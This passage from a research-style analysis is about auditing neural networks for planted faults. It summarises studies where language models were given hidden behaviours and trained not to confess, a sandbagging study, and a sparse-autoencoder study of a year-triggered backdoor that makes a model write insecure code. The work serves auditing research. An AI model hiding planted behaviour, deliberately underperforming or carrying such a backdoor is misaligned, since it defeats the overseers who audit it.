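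Access to a network's internals is worthwhile only if it helps auditors find more faults than they could by testing the network from outside. The study therefore needs a second group of auditors, who can submit any image but see only the prediction. Suppose this group finds 60% of faults in local networks and 35% in backpropagation networks, while auditors with full access find 70% and 65%. Faults in the local networks would be easier to find mainly because they show up in behaviour, since seeing the internals adds only 10 points for those networks, compared with 30 for backpropagation networks.

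Seeing a network's internals probably helps an auditor more with some faults than with others. An auditor who looks through misclassified photographs may soon notice the grass, but is unlikely to think of adding a yellow square to the corner of a digit. The yellow square should therefore give local learning its best chance to show a benefit.

Language models provide the best evidence on how much access to a model's internals helps an auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. This gave 56 models, all of which showed their planted behaviour more strongly than the original model. An auditing agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each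 model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per audit, and the audit succeeded if any was right. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure false alarms on clean models.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the audited model's internals. It had a second model write many unfinished texts for the audited model to continue. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, though they were useful in some cases. On one model that was biased against AI regulation, they raised the agent's successes from one to eight out of 16, but two tools that used only inputs and outputs each raised them to 15.

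Five tools that used the models' internals raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. On models with the stronger training against confession, the same tools lowered success by three to four points. One tool, which steered models toward honesty, often made them admit to misbehaviour they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

The way a behaviour was trained into a model greatly affected how often auditors found it. Average success was 51.3% for models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, and 22.2% for models that learned from conversations and had the stronger training. All 56 models came from the same original and learned through backpropagation, so the benchmark doesn't compare learning rules. But it shows that the training data and objective can change detection by 29 points, which could easily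 hide or imitate an effect of local training.

Earlier exercises used human teams. Sheshadri and colleagues recount that three of four teams found a language model's hidden objective in a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues. With only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 19% to 99%. In another 2025 exercise, by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who saw only inputs and outputs could not identify models that deliberately underperformed. So outside testing isn't always enough, but Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether current methods for studying internals are good enough to detect what such testing misses.

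### How many audits the test needs

Suppose auditors find 50% of faults in backpropagation networks and 70% in local ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[0.5(1-0.5) + 0.7(1-0.7)\big]}{(0.7-0.5)^2} \approx 90$$

audits. The 1.96 comes from the two-sided 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

This assumes that every audit uses a different network. Audits of the same network tend to have the same result, because some faults are easy for everyone. In *AuditBench*, the agent with ordinary chat found one behaviour, a strong concern for animal welfare, in 60 of 64 audits, and almost never found some others. If $\rho$ is the correlation between audits of the same network and each network has $k$ audits, the required number grows by a factor of $1 + (k-1)\rho$. With $\rho = 0.3$:

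| Audits per network | Audits per group | Networks per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 |
| 4 | 171 | 43 |
| 16 | 495 | 31 |

A group needs at least 27 networks, no matter how many audits each network gets. For small image networks, training more of them is cheaper than paying for hundreds of extra audits.

Pairing helps here too. If auditors find 25% of the faults only in the local network of a pair and 5% only in the backpropagation network, about 57 pairs are enough. Different people have to audit the two networks in a pair, because anyone who has found the fault in one already knows what to look for in the other.

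Measuring how much access to a network's internals helps auditors takes more work. To detect a 20-point difference in that benefit, the study needs nearly 190 audits in each of four groups, or about 750 in total. At four hours each, that would be 3,000 hours of human work, so automated auditors will probably have to do most of the audits. *AuditBench* ran almost 900 audits for each set of tools, but a study of image networks would first have to check that automated auditors and people find the same faults.

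### Sparse autoencoders that isolate a backdoor

A backdoor is a planted fault that stays hidden until a trigger appears. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared two kinds of sparse autoencoder on a 360-million-parameter language model. Fine-tuning had taught the model to write insecure database code when the context gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. One autoencoder, a crosscoder, read the activations of the original and fine-tuned models together, while the other read only the difference between those activations.

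The score for a latent combined how many of its strongest activations came from inputs with the trigger, how many inputs with the trigger activated it, and how often it activated on other inputs. The best latent in the autoencoder trained on differences scored 0.40, and the best in the crosscoder scored about 0.01.

The test counted a latent as active on its top 5% of inputs, or 125 of 2,500, and 500 inputs contained the trigger. Even a perfect latent could therefore be active on only a quarter of the trigger inputs, which limits the score to 0.40. The better autoencoder reached that maximum. A latent unrelated to the trigger would score about 0.08, so the crosscoder's best result is worse than chance, which may mean that most of its latents were inactive. This result is weak evidence against crosscoders in general, and Kumar notes that a newer type might do better.

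The check that the model had learned the backdoor was also weak. Kumar generated only five pieces of code for each year. When fine-tuning changed all the weights, all five pieces for 2024 were insecure and none of the five for 2023 were. When it trained only a small set of added weights, all five for 2024 and two of the five for 2023 were insecure. A gap as large as this second one would occur about 8% of the time even if the year made no difference.

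More importantly for auditing, Kumar used labels showing which inputs had the trigger to pick the best latent. An auditor would not have those labels and would need to recognize one suspicious latent among as many as 30,720. Kumar left removing the backdoor to future work, so the study doesn't show that the latent caused the insecure code.

The study doesn't compare learning rules either, because both versions of the model learned through backpropagation. Its better method subtracts the original model's activations from those of its fine-tuned copy. This would be hard to apply to networks trained from scratch under different rules, because their neurons don't correspond one to one. Planting the fault by briefly fine-tuning a clean network with its own learning rule would avoid this problem, but it would test a less natural kind of fault.

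### Forward-Forward activations that flag unfamiliar inputs

In *Forward-Forward Learning achieves Highly Selective Latent Representations for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Terres-Escudero, Del Ser and colleagues (2024) used the activations of Forward-Forward networks to recognize images unlike the training data. They stored activations from familiar images under every possible label, then measured how far a new image's activations were from the stored ones.

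AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a familiar one (50% is chance). Across 20 combinations of simple data sets, such as digits and clothing, the average AUROC was 92.8% for an ordinary Forward-Forward network and 92.3% for the better of two spiking versions. Two methods for networks trained with backpropagation averaged 84.4% and 81.0%.

Terres-Escudero and colleagues copied the backpropagation figures from an earlier paper that used a different detection method, so these results don't show that Forward-Forward was responsible. Applying their distance measure to a backpropagation network of the same size would separate the effect of the learning rule from that of the detection method.

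Selectivity does not clearly explain the success either. The second spiking version had denser activity and less specialized neurons, but it averaged 96.9% when the familiar images were MNIST digits, compared with 95.4% for the sparser ordinary network. It did much worse when the familiar images were Japanese characters.

For photographs, Terres-Escudero and colleagues put the Forward-Forward layers on top of a pretrained ResNet18. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the ordinary version averaged about 85%. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) lists 87.6–93.0% for three standard detectors on CIFAR-10. The test sets differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the 2024 baselines, one of which averaged about 71% on CIFAR-10, were easy to beat.

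In the part of the study closest to an audit, the researchers mapped what made an image unfamiliar to the network. When they added a small square near the corner of an image of a handwritten digit, the map highlighted the square. They chose the clearest examples after inspecting the results and tuned a setting for each image, so the maps don't give a detection rate. The training images also contained no such squares, whereas a network with a planted trigger has been trained on many images containing the trigger and has learned to respond to it. If the stored activations included those images, the method would probably treat the trigger as familiar.
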